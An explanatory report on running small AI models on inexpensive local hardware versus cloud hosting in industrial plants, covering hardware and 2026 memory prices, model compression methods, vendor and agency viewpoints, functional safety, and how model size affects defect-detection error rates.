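# Running small AI models on inexpensive local hardware: safety and reliability compared with cloud hosting

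## Edge, cloud and how a model is made small enough for cheap hardware

Edge deployment means running a trained AI model on or near the machine that produces the data. A cloud-hosted model, or hosted model, runs in a remote data centre, and the plant reaches it over a network. In both cases the model performs inference, which means it takes in new data and produces an output, such as a label, a number or a sentence. Training, which fits the model to examples beforehand, usually happens on large computers in either case.

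A vibration sensor on a pump's housing can supply readings to a model that checks whether the bearing is wearing out. With a hosted model, the readings go over the internet to a data centre, and the result comes back the same way. With edge deployment, the model runs on a small computer in a cabinet near the pump, and perhaps only a daily summary leaves the site. Either system can fail to flag a real fault (a miss) or flag a fault that isn't there (a false alarm). It can also give no answer because the network is down or the small computer has failed. Availability is the share of time in which a system can give an answer when asked.

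People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as edge inference if it runs at or near the source of the data, even if it uses nearby servers or the cloud when needed. It reserves "on-device" for a model that runs on a single phone or computer. People in industry tend to call both "edge".

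Chen and colleagues also describe the basic trade-off in their survey. A request to a distant data centre suffers network delay, sends possibly sensitive data off the premises, uses bandwidth, and fails where the connection is poor. Small models on local devices usually perform worse than the best hosted ones, and many devices cannot handle long inputs or several users at once. However, the survey mainly considers language models on mobile networks. A factory with wired connections and a model that reads one sensor avoids much of both sets of problems.

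### What runs in plants now

Most industrial edge models are small and highly specialised, and people still make the final decision in safety-critical businesses, according to a Computer Weekly survey of deployments. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical and automation equipment, analyses temperature and vibration on local controllers and servers to predict machine problems. It also uses cameras over conveyors to reject flawed products automatically. Renault monitors its welding robots for defects. Siemens Energy puts sensors on transformers and other high-voltage equipment and checks for irregular readings on site.

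In visual inspection, a model sorts each camera image into classes such as "sound" and "scratched". In vibration monitoring, software usually breaks the signal into its component frequencies, and the model checks for the pattern that a worn bearing or a loose mounting produces. Anomaly detection is more general and suits plants that have few examples of real faults, which is most plants, since faults are rare. Engineers train the model on data from normal running. It then computes a score for how far the current readings are from normal, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

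Operator assistants are a newer application. They are language models that answer technicians' questions, for instance about an error code or a page of the manual. A small language model is one that fits on local hardware, which in practice means it has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. According to *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026), industrial applications of language models, such as writing code for machine controllers, have so far relied on hosted models.

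The savings that companies claim from these systems deserve some caution. Computer Weekly repeats a claim that Renault saved €270 million in 2023 with the help of its "Industrial Metaverse", a system that analyses data from 12,000 connected machines. The figure is a company's claim about a whole programme, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from AI, let alone from running the AI locally.

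In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme that arranges a plant's devices and networks in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

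Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, which supply data for training models and spotting deviations. Level 1 holds the local controllers, chiefly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers that repeatedly read inputs, run a program and set outputs. CISA notes that some modern PLCs already run light predictive models to detect anomalies locally, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Level 2 covers the supervision of one line or process, including its control-room screens. Models at this level check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. Level 3 covers a whole site, and models there predict maintenance needs from stored operating data and provide recommendations to staff. Levels 4 and 5 are the enterprise networks, where CISA places language models, which may work on data exported from the plant.

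Predictive models typically sit at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. A Purdue level describes a position in a network, not a physical location, so a maintenance model at level 3 may run in a cabinet on site or in a data centre abroad. Still, running an operator assistant on a cheap board beside the production line would put a language model several levels below its usual place.

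Demand for local hardware seems to be growing. Tu (2026), in *Industrial PC orders rise on edge AI demand*, reports stronger orders at industrial PC makers as AI spreads into factories, though the talk of a "new growth cycle" comes from the vendors.

### The hardware, from microcontroller to data centre

A model can run in several places between the sensor and the data centre. A microcontroller is a single chip with a processor and very little memory, found inside devices such as sensors and motor drives. A controller, such as a programmable logic controller (PLC), runs the machine. A gateway is a small computer that collects data from several machines and passes it on. Many gateways resemble single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi, and some have an AI chip. A plant server stands in a cabinet or server room on the premises and serves many machines or people at once. Chen and colleagues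 write that one shared server near its users needs little coordination, reduces traffic to the outside and improves privacy. The server's memory, computing power and electricity supply limit which models it can run.

The table gives typical figures. Renney and colleagues measured the power draw of the two small boards while a language model was running, and their paper also gives the power range for data-centre processors. Board prices are 2025 and 2026 list prices from Nvidia and the British board maker Raspberry Pi. PLC and server makers commonly sell by quotation, so the prices for their products are only rough orders of magnitude.

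| Class | Memory | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (Raspberry Pi Pico) | 264 kilobytes | well under 1 W | $4 |
| Controller (PLC) | under a megabyte to a few gigabytes | a few watts to a few tens | hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| Gateway-class board without an AI chip (Raspberry Pi 5) | 1 to 16 GB | about 11 W | $45 to $385 |
| Gateway-class board with a graphics processor (Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super kit) | 8 GB | 12 to 13 W | $399 |
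| Plant server with graphics processors | tens to hundreds of gigabytes | several hundred watts or more | several thousand dollars upwards |
| Data-centre graphics processor | 80 GB on common models | 300 to 380 W or more each | rented, as part of a service |

A bare board needs an enclosure, a power supply and cooling before it can be installed, and a factory version also has to survive heat, dust and vibration.

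Software-only inference runs a model on a processor the machine already has, with no added AI chip. Examples include a PLC that runs a small anomaly detector alongside its control program and a Raspberry Pi that does everything on its main processor. The plant does not have to buy or power any new hardware, but the model competes with other tasks for processor time. Renney and colleagues note that an accelerator frees the main processor for reading sensors and communicating.

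Whether software-only inference is practical depends mostly on the size of the model. Suppose a simple vibration model has 100,000 parameters and uses each of them once per reading. A modest processor that does 100 million multiplications a second can do the roughly 100,000 required in about a millisecond. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters needs roughly 1.5 billion multiplications, 15,000 times as many, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) it produces, and it has to fetch all those parameters from memory each time.

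Measurements by Renney and colleagues support this. They gave several small boards the same short prompt, capped the answer at 100 tokens, and averaged five runs. One model they tested was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese family of openly available language models. On a bare Raspberry Pi 5 it produced 0.3 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer would take more than five minutes. With an add-on AI chip, the same board reached 6.3 tokens per second. The Jetson reached 6.9 on its main processor and 9.1 on its graphics processor, which cuts the time for the answer to 11 seconds.

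But the figure for the bare Pi looks low. Its processor has four cores at 2.4 GHz and the Jetson's has six at up to 1.7 GHz, so a gap of more than twentyfold is larger than their specifications would suggest. Slower memory and the software set-up may each explain some of it, though the paper cautions that its design does not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the software. A bare Pi may therefore be capable of more than 0.3 tokens per second. None of this matters much for a small predictive model.

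### Memory prices in 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 has made cheap boards much more expensive. The 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5 cost $80 at first. BGR's *Not Even The Raspberry Pi Is Safe From The RAM Crisis* reports that it rose to $95 in December 2025, $125 in February 2026 and $175 in April. The 16 GB version started at $120 and reached $385 after a further rise, which TechRadar's *Raspberry Pi 5 price hike* dates to November 2026.

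Raspberry Pi said in April that the price of the memory chips on its boards had risen seven-fold in a year. It had earlier blamed competition for factory capacity from the build-out of AI data centres, in *More memory-driven price rises*. For a while it did not raise the prices of the boards with the least memory. On 1 October, however, the 2 GB Pi 5 went up by $12.50 to $77.50, as announced in *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* (Upton, 2026). The 1 GB board stayed at $45, the price set in December 2025.

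Boards with AI chips have also become more expensive. ServerNews' *NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson*, a Russian report on Nvidia's range of small AI computers, shows the Jetson Orin Nano Super kit rising from $249 to $399 and the top AGX Thor kit from $3,499 to $5,499. Nvidia gave no reason, but industry observers attribute the increases to memory costs, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. That seems right, since CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already begun retiring older modules because it lacked affordable memory for them. Early retirement may be worse than a price rise for a plant that expects to replace a failed module with an identical one in eight years' time.

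Industrial computers have also become more expensive. In the Taiwanese report *記憶體狂漲、客戶「邊罵邊下單」* (roughly, "Memory prices soar, customers curse as they order"), published by UDN, the industrial PC maker Advantech acknowledges that quotes for some systems have doubled. It was receiving only 40 to 60 per cent of the older-type memory it ordered.

Hosted models need memory too. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Nvidia's biggest customers have heard that AI servers will, in many cases, cost over 15 per cent more from early 2027. That is a smaller increase than the 60 per cent on a Jetson kit, but the two are hard to compare because a plant that uses a hosted model pays more only if the provider passes the increase on. Raspberry Pi calls the situation temporary. TechRadar reports that memory makers expect supply to stay tight until some time between 2028 and 2030.

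The effect on edge deployment depends on the size of the model. A vibration model that fits in a few hundred kilobytes can still run on a $4 chip or a $45 board, but a language model needs gigabytes of memory, which has become expensive.

### Making a model smaller

Compression is the general name for making a trained model smaller, and the usual methods are quantization, pruning and distillation. The reason to bother is a short sum. A computer normally stores each parameter of a language model as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. For 8 billion parameters:

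8 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB

An 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 GB for its parameters at 8 bits each, and 4 GB at 4 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 140 GB, as Chen and colleagues note, which is more than one 80 GB data-centre processor can hold.

Those totals cover only the parameters. While it writes an answer, a language model also stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. In a common 8-billion-parameter design with 32 layers, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at 2 bytes each. The total is about 131 kilobytes per token, or roughly 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The operating system also needs memory.

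**Quantization** stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Find the smallest and largest weight in a group. (Weights are the parameters that multiply the model's inputs, and they make up nearly all of the total.)
2. Lay evenly spaced levels across that range. With b bits there are 2^b levels, and so 2^b − 1 gaps between them.
3. Replace each weight with the number of the nearest level, and store that number.
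4. During inference, convert the number back into the value of its level and calculate as usual.

Rounding to the nearest level can move a weight by at most half a gap:

largest error = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2 × (2^b − 1))

For weights between −1 and 1, the range is 2. At 8 bits there are 255 gaps, and the largest error is 1/255, or about 0.004. At 4 bits there are 15 gaps, and the largest error is 1/15, or about 0.067, which is 17 times as large. A weight of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.302 at 8 bits and 0.333 at 4 bits.

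An error of 0.067 is small relative to a weight of 1 but large relative to weights near zero, which make up the bulk of most trained networks. At 4 bits, the simple method turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.067, nearly seven times its true value. Practical 4-bit formats therefore split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own range. If the weights in one block run only from −0.1 to 0.1, the largest error there falls to 0.0067. Storing one 16-bit scaling number for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which increases the size of the 8-billion-parameter model from 4 GB to 4.5 GB.

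Renney and colleagues used a block-wise format of this sort throughout. They also cite reports that going from 16 to 4 bits shrinks a model by 4 to 16 times. The change in bit width accounts for a factor of four, so any further reduction must come from something else. They describe the loss of accuracy as modest, although an average can hide changes in particular cases.

Quantization is popular partly because an engineer can apply it to a finished model without retraining it, and often without access to the original training data.

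**Pruning** removes some of the model's parameters. The engineer scores each weight, most simply by its absolute value, on the theory that a weight near zero contributes little. The engineer then sets the lowest-scoring share, say half, to zero and trains the model a little more so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss. This cycle may repeat until accuracy falls too far.

Removing weights scattered through a model saves less memory than the share removed suggests. A layer with a million 8-bit weights occupies 1,000 kilobytes. Removing half leaves 500 kilobytes of weights, but the file must also record where they belong. At one bit per original position, that adds 125 kilobytes, for a total of 625. An ordinary processor may not run the model any faster either, because it still multiplies by zero where weights were removed unless the software skips those steps. Engineers can avoid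 both problems by removing entire units, such as a neuron with all its connections. This leaves a smaller, regular model that runs faster on any hardware, but it also removes some useful weights.

**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a large model, the teacher, inspects photographs of welds. For one photograph it gives a probability of 0.70 to porosity (gas bubbles in the metal), 0.25 to a crack and 0.05 to a sound weld. A human label would record only "porosity". The engineer collects the teacher's probabilities for many thousands of images and then adjusts the small model, the student, until its own come close. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy:

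L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for class i and qᵢ is the student's. If the student starts at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, L is about 0.87. It reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the student matches the teacher exactly. From this one photograph the student picks up that the weld is probably porous and also that porosity and cracks can look alike, which the human label leaves out.

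With language models, the teacher often just writes answers and the student trains on them. Renney and colleagues tested one such model, a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model. Distillation takes more resources than quantization because it needs a capable teacher, plenty of representative data and a full round of training. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

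Engineers often combine the methods, distilling first and quantizing last. At 8 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill all the memory of an 8 GB Raspberry Pi, so the plant needs the 16 GB board, which costs $385 at 2026 prices. At 4 bits, the same model fits on the 8 GB board, which costs $175, with room for the cache and the operating system. This saves the plant $210 per device. However, the largest model that Renney and colleagues ran on the bare Pi had 3 billion parameters at 4 bits, and it produced 0.14 tokens per second, or about twelve minutes for a short paragraph. Even if their set-up was unusually slow, a model more than twice that size would probably need an AI chip.

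## Four views on where an industrial AI model should run

The people who build, sell, use and oversee industrial AI disagree about where a plant's models should run. Some want them on site, some prefer a hosted model that many plants share, and others divide the work between the two. Government agencies and safety engineers treat location as secondary because they want safety to rest on equipment and people outside the model. Vendors have published most of the arguments for the first three views, so it helps to know what each one sells.

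### Run the model on site

*AI Suite on Industrial Edge* is by Siemens, a German automation company that sells software for running models on factory computers. Its example is an electronics assembly line where a camera photographs each circuit board and a model on a nearby computer passes or fails it. Siemens argues that a cloud-hosted model would need a constant connection, cost money for every data transaction and answer too slowly for a moving line.

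Pietro Antonio Ciclese, a marketing engineer at the chip maker Ambarella, says a hosted model takes 200 to 500 milliseconds to return its first token. On a conveyor moving at one metre per second, a part travels 20 to 50 centimetres in that time, which may carry it past the arm that should have pushed it off the line. Ciclese gives no source for the figure, and it applies to language models. A model that only sorts images produces no tokens, so its delay depends mostly on the network and the size of the image. The plant could also allow for the delay by moving the arm half a metre down the line.

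The argument for local hardware is much harder to rebut when a model's output feeds directly back into a machine's controls. Aaron Brown, chief executive of the manufacturing software vendor Rapta, writes in Smart Industry's *AI stokes debate over cloud-powered compute vs. on-prem* that some applications need an answer within a millisecond and that the cloud will never provide one that fast. He is right about the physics, because light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. A data centre more than 100 kilometres away could not return an answer in time even if it computed one instantly.

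Brown cares at least as much about downtime. A plant that relies on a hosted model can lose access to it if the data centre or internet connection fails, or if the AI vendor has a fault of its own. The vendor might also go out of business, and the product could be discontinued. A company that owns its hardware and software can keep running them, although nobody may be left to fix the software.

Confidentiality is another reason to run a model on site. Recipes and process settings can represent decades of know-how, and Brown notes that a local model can run on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Vendors are still adding support for this. Siemens (2026) planned to release certified security functions for air-gapped operation of its own platform only in the second half of 2026.

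Some academics share the concern about data. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) use language models to turn documents about a digital twin (a computer model of a physical system, updated with live data) into a formal description of the twin. Such documents often contain proprietary information that a company cannot send to a cloud service. The researchers recommend local models of around 20 billion parameters, with software that checks the output for logical errors and returns it to the model for repair. They report that local models can match the quality of larger ones with this help. But they ran their experiments on cloud computers to complete enough trials, and they used academic papers as a first step before trying real industrial documents. A 20-billion-parameter model needs 10 GB of memory for its parameters at 4 bits each, which is more than the cheaper boards have.

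On-site costs are said to be fixed at purchase, but whether that saves money depends on how often the plant uses the model. A camera that takes ten pictures a second around the clock produces 864,000 a day. If a cloud provider charges a hundredth of a cent for each, the plant pays about $86 a day, or more than $31,000 a year. A $399 board that draws 13 watts uses about 114 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $17 at 15 cents each. But if technicians ask a maintenance assistant 50 questions a day at 5 cents a question, the cloud service costs about $900 a year, less than a plant server. Ciclese accepts that cloud pricing works for occasional, valuable queries. Brown adds that cloud prices can change drastically when a contract comes up for renewal, but the memory shortage of 2026 has made the price of replacement hardware unpredictable too.

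These arguments matter little if small models perform too poorly to use. Brown says that a model built for one application often outperforms a broad one, though he offers no measurements. Upstarts Media's *This Startup Says It's Beating Anthropic And OpenAI In Industrial AI* reports a bolder claim by the start-up Squint that its system, built on a 2-billion-parameter model tuned for manufacturing, beats comparable set-ups from Anthropic and OpenAI on complex industrial problems. Squint ran the benchmark itself. One of the rivals was OpenAI's File Search, a tool for finding passages in documents, so the difference may come from the search as much as from the model.

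People with no hardware to sell make more modest claims. The analyst firm Forrester says in *Manufacturing's AI Future Will Be Decided At The Gemba* that speed, context, resilience and trust often matter more on the plant floor than the size of the model. ("Gemba" is Japanese for the place where the work happens.) Michaël Bikard, a professor of strategy at the business school Insead, told Computer Weekly that new technologies usually gain ground by beating the status quo in narrow contexts. In infrastructure, he said, this often means constant monitoring at a speed or scale that people and centralised systems cannot sustain.

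Supporters of on-site models concede that the approach has considerable limits. Ciclese says that a camera powered through its network cable may get only 15 to 30 watts for everything, including the image sensor and the video encoder. A board that draws 12 or 13 watts for the model alone would use most of a 15-watt budget. He also accepts that memory speed and heat limit what a sealed device can do, and that a shipped product may perform differently from its benchmark. Brown leaves large simulations and the training of big models to the cloud.

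Siemens concedes that updates can be a burden. It says that without management software, installing a new model at fifty stations on three sites would take fifty manual operations. Siemens sells such software, but the problem is real for anyone with a large fleet (all the devices that run a given model for one operator or vendor).

### Host it in the cloud

Volkswagen provides perhaps the best-known industrial case for cloud hosting. It built a shared system called the Digital Production Platform with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Reuters' *Volkswagen extends Amazon cloud partnership to save costs with AI* (2025) reports that the carmaker extended the arrangement in August 2025 for another five years. According to Volkswagen Group's *More efficient, smarter, more resilient*, 43 of the group's 114 production sites use the platform, which lets the group introduce a new system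 in the same form at all 43. Volkswagen puts the medium-term savings from standardisation in the double-digit millions.

Volkswagen also says that AWS's high availability lets it host production-critical systems in the cloud and reduces the risk of line stoppages. This is nearly the opposite of Brown's argument, but both could be right about different plants. Unlike a neglected computer in a cabinet, a professional data centre has staff on duty at night and spare machines ready to take over. However, the plant still needs a connection to reach the data centre.

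The other attraction is faster rollout. In an AWS customer story, Stefan Krawinkel, head of generative AI at Volkswagen Production, says his team introduced a maintenance chatbot at eight plants in three weeks. Before the shared platform, deployments took months and plants duplicated each other's work, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Volkswagen accelerates AI-powered production with 5-year AWS extension*. AWS is unlikely to include complaints in a customer story, but it makes sense that one shared copy is quicker to introduce and correct than a copy in every factory.

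Still, some of these benefits come from managing models centrally, which a company can do without hosting them centrally. The Siemens software tracks versions across sites and can introduce an update in stages or reverse it, while the models run beside the machines.

Audi, one of Volkswagen's brands, now runs the screens that guide assembly workers from its own production cloud, which has already eliminated more than 1,000 industrial PCs. Audi expects less hardware on site, lower maintenance costs and better IT security. In a body shop at Neckarsulm, software versions of programmable logic controllers now run in this cloud and coordinate about 100 robots with millisecond precision. Audi calls the system Edge Cloud 4 Production, and the name and the timing suggest that the servers are close to the line. The system is therefore good evidence for replacing many small computers with a few large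 ones, but weaker evidence for sending the work to a distant data centre.

BMW's system is closer to a real test of remote inspection. Axis, which supplies the cameras, says they send images from the line to BMW's cloud-based AIQX platform and that staff can see the results immediately. "Immediately" does not have to mean within milliseconds, because staff reading results on a screen can tolerate delays that would ruin a control loop.

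AI laboratories make a different case, based on what the largest models can do. Anthropic's *IFS Nexus Black* describes Resolve, an assistant for field engineers that the software company IFS built on Anthropic's Claude models. To diagnose a fault, Resolve compares photographs of equipment and plant schematics with sensor data. Anthropic says that engineers resolve faults 25 per cent faster with it. At one Scottish distillery of William Grant & Sons, 38 per cent of repairs had been reactive, made only after something went wrong. The team there expects to save £8.4 million a year once the system is in routine use.

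Engineering work is even more demanding. Anthropic's *UST is bringing Claude to physical AI* (2026) describes UST, a services company that tests chip designs before production. Claude reads the schematics, writes the tests and runs them, in tasks that can last for hours. A board that produces a few tokens per second would be too slow for this work. UST reports that its testing system has cut validation times by 50 to 70 per cent, but it achieved that before it finished adding Claude, so the figure does not measure the hosted model's performance. Neither of Anthropic's accounts makes the comparison a plant would want, between Claude and a smaller local model.

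Cloud companies now concede that hosting does not suit every plant. AWS's *Pattern 3*, part of its design advice to customers, lists latency, poor connectivity and large volumes of sensor data as reasons why cloud-only inference is sometimes not enough. Microsoft (2026) offers large models that run on a customer's premises even when fully disconnected. A later post on its Azure Arc blog, *Bringing AI to the Factory Floor with Foundry Local* (liranlyabock_microsoft, 2026), extends the offer to a single server on the factory floor or inside an electrical cabinet. Anthropic acknowledges that offshore wind farms need systems that work without a signal. These admissions are significant because they come from sellers of hosted services, although Microsoft also earns money from the local version.

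### Divide the work

Computer Weekly found that most edge deployments were hybrids in which people handled most of the training and evaluation and the local model handled inference. Siemens assumes a similar division, with training in the cloud or on the company's own servers. Central training is therefore compatible with the view that models should run on site. The more distinctive proposal, which engineers call escalation, divides inference itself, so that a local model handles routine cases and passes difficult ones to a larger model or a person.

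Chen and colleagues, university researchers, argue for combining devices, nearby servers and the cloud to offset the weaknesses of each. A nearby server can hold a larger model than a device can, and it can still use the cloud when necessary.

Chen and colleagues also describe splitting a single model across the device, the nearby server and the cloud. This allows the use of a model too large for any one local machine, but if part of it is in the cloud, every answer depends on the connection. With two complete models, the local one can keep working when the network fails, which is important in a factory.

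AWS recommends the version with a separate local model for stations that regularly lose their connection. The model on site classifies the readings, and the system contacts the cloud only for the small fraction of anomalies that engineers need to compare with historical data. AWS says a cloud-only design would stop working entirely during an outage. The company sells software for both the local and cloud parts of the system.

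HPE supplies computing infrastructure for both factories and data centres. In Manufacturing Today's *Industrial AI is becoming hybrid by design*, its enterprise architect Saleh Al-Nemer argues for dividing the work between the two. He describes a plant where a model inspects anodes as they leave a furnace. Catching a bad anode there saves the factory from putting it through another 25 steps, which he says can save millions of dollars. That decision has to happen on site and in time. Training and comparisons between factories are less urgent, so they can stay in a central system.

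Al-Nemer considers resilience more important than latency in many critical operations. He says manufacturers should first identify which functions must continue when the connection is poor, then use that to decide where to run the models. He also wants a central team to set security rules and access rights for every site, much as a phone company manages thousands of masts that can each operate locally. This would combine the independence that supporters of on-site models want with the single point of control that supporters of cloud hosting want.

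Running models on local hardware adds complexity. Chen and colleagues accept that edge devices differ in memory, computing power and connection quality, so work is harder to coordinate across them than across the uniform machines in a data centre. Al-Nemer admits that sensors for old machinery are expensive and that too few people understand both manufacturing and AI. One factory he describes was replacing 100-megabit network links with links 10 to 100 times as fast. A plant with two models also has to maintain both, along with the rule for escalating cases from the local model to the hosted one. If the local model is confidently wrong about a cracked part, the case may never reach the hosted model.

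### Put safety outside the model

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps equipment from harming people when something fails. Its best-known international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and programmable systems that people's safety depends on. Engineers assume that any component can fail and look for ways to prevent the resulting injury. For example, a robot cell usually has a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate, whatever the robot's program is doing. The switch works equally well whether the robot's vision model runs on local hardware or in the cloud.

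In December 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA, ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and other agencies apply the same thinking to AI. They write that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. One reason is that a language model can invent a plausible but false reading or instruction. When a model controls equipment directly, problems can also grow before operators notice them. The agencies therefore want operators to keep control of critical functions and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, whether the model is local or hosted.

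They also advise companies to check whether they need AI at all, since an established method may do the job with less risk. Their worked example is a fictional model that should warn of generator failures 30 days in advance. Its requirements include rare false alarms, protection for the data and a limit on how much network capacity it uses. A half-second delay would not matter for such a warning, so low latency, the strongest argument for local inference, does not apply here.

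The agencies have no product to sell, but contributors to the guidance included Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. The guidance is voluntary and recommends a good deal of network monitoring and access control. The oil company BP and Australian infrastructure operators also contributed.

The agencies warn that cloud-based control systems can add delay and security risks, and they advise companies not to share sensitive data with models, especially ones that an outside party hosts. They tell buyers to ask whether a vendor's product can work on site without continuous internet access. For systems that send data out of the plant, they prefer designs that give the outside system no permanent way back in. Over a strictly one-way link, a hosted model can advise people but cannot send a command to a machine. A plant that followed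 all of this advice would probably run most of the models involved in control on its own premises.

The agencies also concede problems with their own approach. Adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. International technical standards for AI mostly deal with office-type computing, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The agencies say it is still unclear whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for operational technology. Operators who rely on AI may also gradually lose the manual skills they need to serve as a backup.

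Outside controls also have limits. The gate switch protects a worker from the robot, but it cannot catch a defective weld that the vision model missed. A plant can be safe for its staff and still ship faulty parts or stop the line for false alarms. For those problems, the choice of model and where it runs matter a great deal, even if the agencies are entirely right about safety.

### The facts in dispute

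Part of the disagreement is about priorities. A company with a secret recipe may accept a weaker model to keep its data at home, and a company with 114 factories may care more about having one version of everything. But much of it turns on questions that measurements could answer:

- How many more errors do small models make than large hosted ones on the same industrial task? If the difference is negligible for inspecting welds, the capability of a hosted model is no reason to use one for that job.
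- What does compression change that an average accuracy figure hides? A model could keep its overall score and still miss more of one rare, expensive fault.
- Which arrangement gives an answer when the plant needs it? Brown and Volkswagen make opposite claims about downtime, and neither provides outage records.
- Does the installed model keep working as it did in testing, and can engineers change it when they need to? Local copies are slow to update, while a hosted model may change when the plant would rather it didn't.
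- Who can see what the model is doing and step in? A hosted service makes central monitoring easier, but it also puts part of the system in someone else's hands.

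## How model size affects error rates

Small models can be about as accurate as large ones on narrow tasks, such as finding scratches on sheet steel, where the input always has the same form and there are few possible answers. They do much worse at open-ended diagnosis, such as working out why a whole system has stopped. The evidence on narrow tasks comes partly from industrial images, while most of the evidence on diagnosis comes from computer operations.

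### Why small differences matter when faults are rare

Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts a day, of which 500 are defective. Model A catches 99 per cent of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of the good ones. Model B catches 97 per cent and wrongly rejects 1.5 per cent.

| Result per day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 495 | 485 |
| Misses | 5 | 15 |
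| False alarms | about 498 | about 1,493 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Share of rejected parts that are defective | 50% | 25% |

The models differ by one percentage point in overall accuracy, but B makes three times as many errors of each kind. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that passed every part would also be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

False alarms outnumber misses because there are 199 good parts for every defective one. If p is the share of parts that are defective, r the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of good parts it wrongly rejects, then:

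share of rejected parts that are defective = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

If only 0.05 per cent of parts were defective, this share would fall to about 9 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B. Lowering B's threshold to match A's catch rate would add more false alarms.

Suppose a missed defect costs $500 in returns and a false alarm costs $1 to recheck. Model A's errors would then cost about $3,000 a day and B's about $9,000. At a hundredth of a cent per picture, a hosted model would cost only $10 a day for this line, so it would be well worth paying for if it performed like A and the local model performed like B. Small tests often can't establish whether the larger model is actually better.

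On a test with 200 defective parts, model A would miss about two and model B about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test would need about 765 defective parts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at a 5 per cent significance level. This line produces that many in a day and a half, but a slower line might take months.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) compared versions of YOLOv5, a widely used model for finding objects in images, on 202 pictures of fabric. A 14.3-megabyte version classified 201 correctly, and a 3.7-megabyte version classified 199. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the smaller version was the most accurate, and chose it because it needed less memory and computation. They warn that they chose this version using the same pictures they used to report its accuracy, which makes the result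 look better than it would on new fabric.

### Narrow tasks with fixed inputs

*Real-Time Industrial Defect Detection on Edge Hardware Using Fine-Tuned YOLOv8* (Ezeji and Rijal, 2026), from the small Nigerian company Zema AI Labs, gives a more detailed comparison. Ezeji and Rijal trained four sizes of YOLOv8, a later version of the same kind of model, on two public image collections. One shows six types of defect on hot-rolled steel. From the other, MVTec AD, they used 13 product categories with 58 types of defect.

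Each model draws boxes around the defects it finds. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Recall is the share of real defects the model finds, so the miss rate is 100 per cent minus recall. Precision is the share of its boxes that mark a real defect. The main score, mean average precision, combines precision and recall across many alarm thresholds and averages the result over the defect types.

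| Parameters | Steel: score | Steel: recall | Steel: precision | MVTec: score | MVTec: recall | MVTec: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 73.6% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.6% | 58.4% |
| 11.2 million | 73.3% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 72.2% | 64.8% | 69.7% |
| 25.9 million | 73.2% | 65.3% | 69.9% | 72.4% | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| 43.6 million | 74.1% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 71.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% |

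On steel, the largest model had more than 14 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only half a point higher, and the smallest found the most defects. On the more varied products, the smallest model scored 2.7 points below the best. It still found as many defects as the others, but 42 per cent of its boxes were wrong, compared with 31 per cent for the largest. The main effect of switching a plant to the smallest model would be more false alarms.

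The largest model didn't perform best on MVTec either. Ezeji and Rijal think it had too few examples to learn from and fitted the training images too closely, while the smallest lacked the capacity for 58 types. That is plausible, since about 750 training images for 58 types is roughly 13 each. But Ezeji and Rijal don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so some of these gaps might disappear if the models were trained again.

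Models of every size did poorly on some defects. On crazing, a fine web of surface cracks, the smallest model scored 47.6 per cent and the largest 50.6 per cent. The 11.2-million-parameter version scored only 4.9 per cent on bent wires in a metal grid. Ezeji and Rijal attribute these results to the method of drawing a box around each defect, which suits a scratch but not a flaw spread through a repeating pattern. They recommend anomaly detection for those cases, which would probably help more than a bigger version of the same model.

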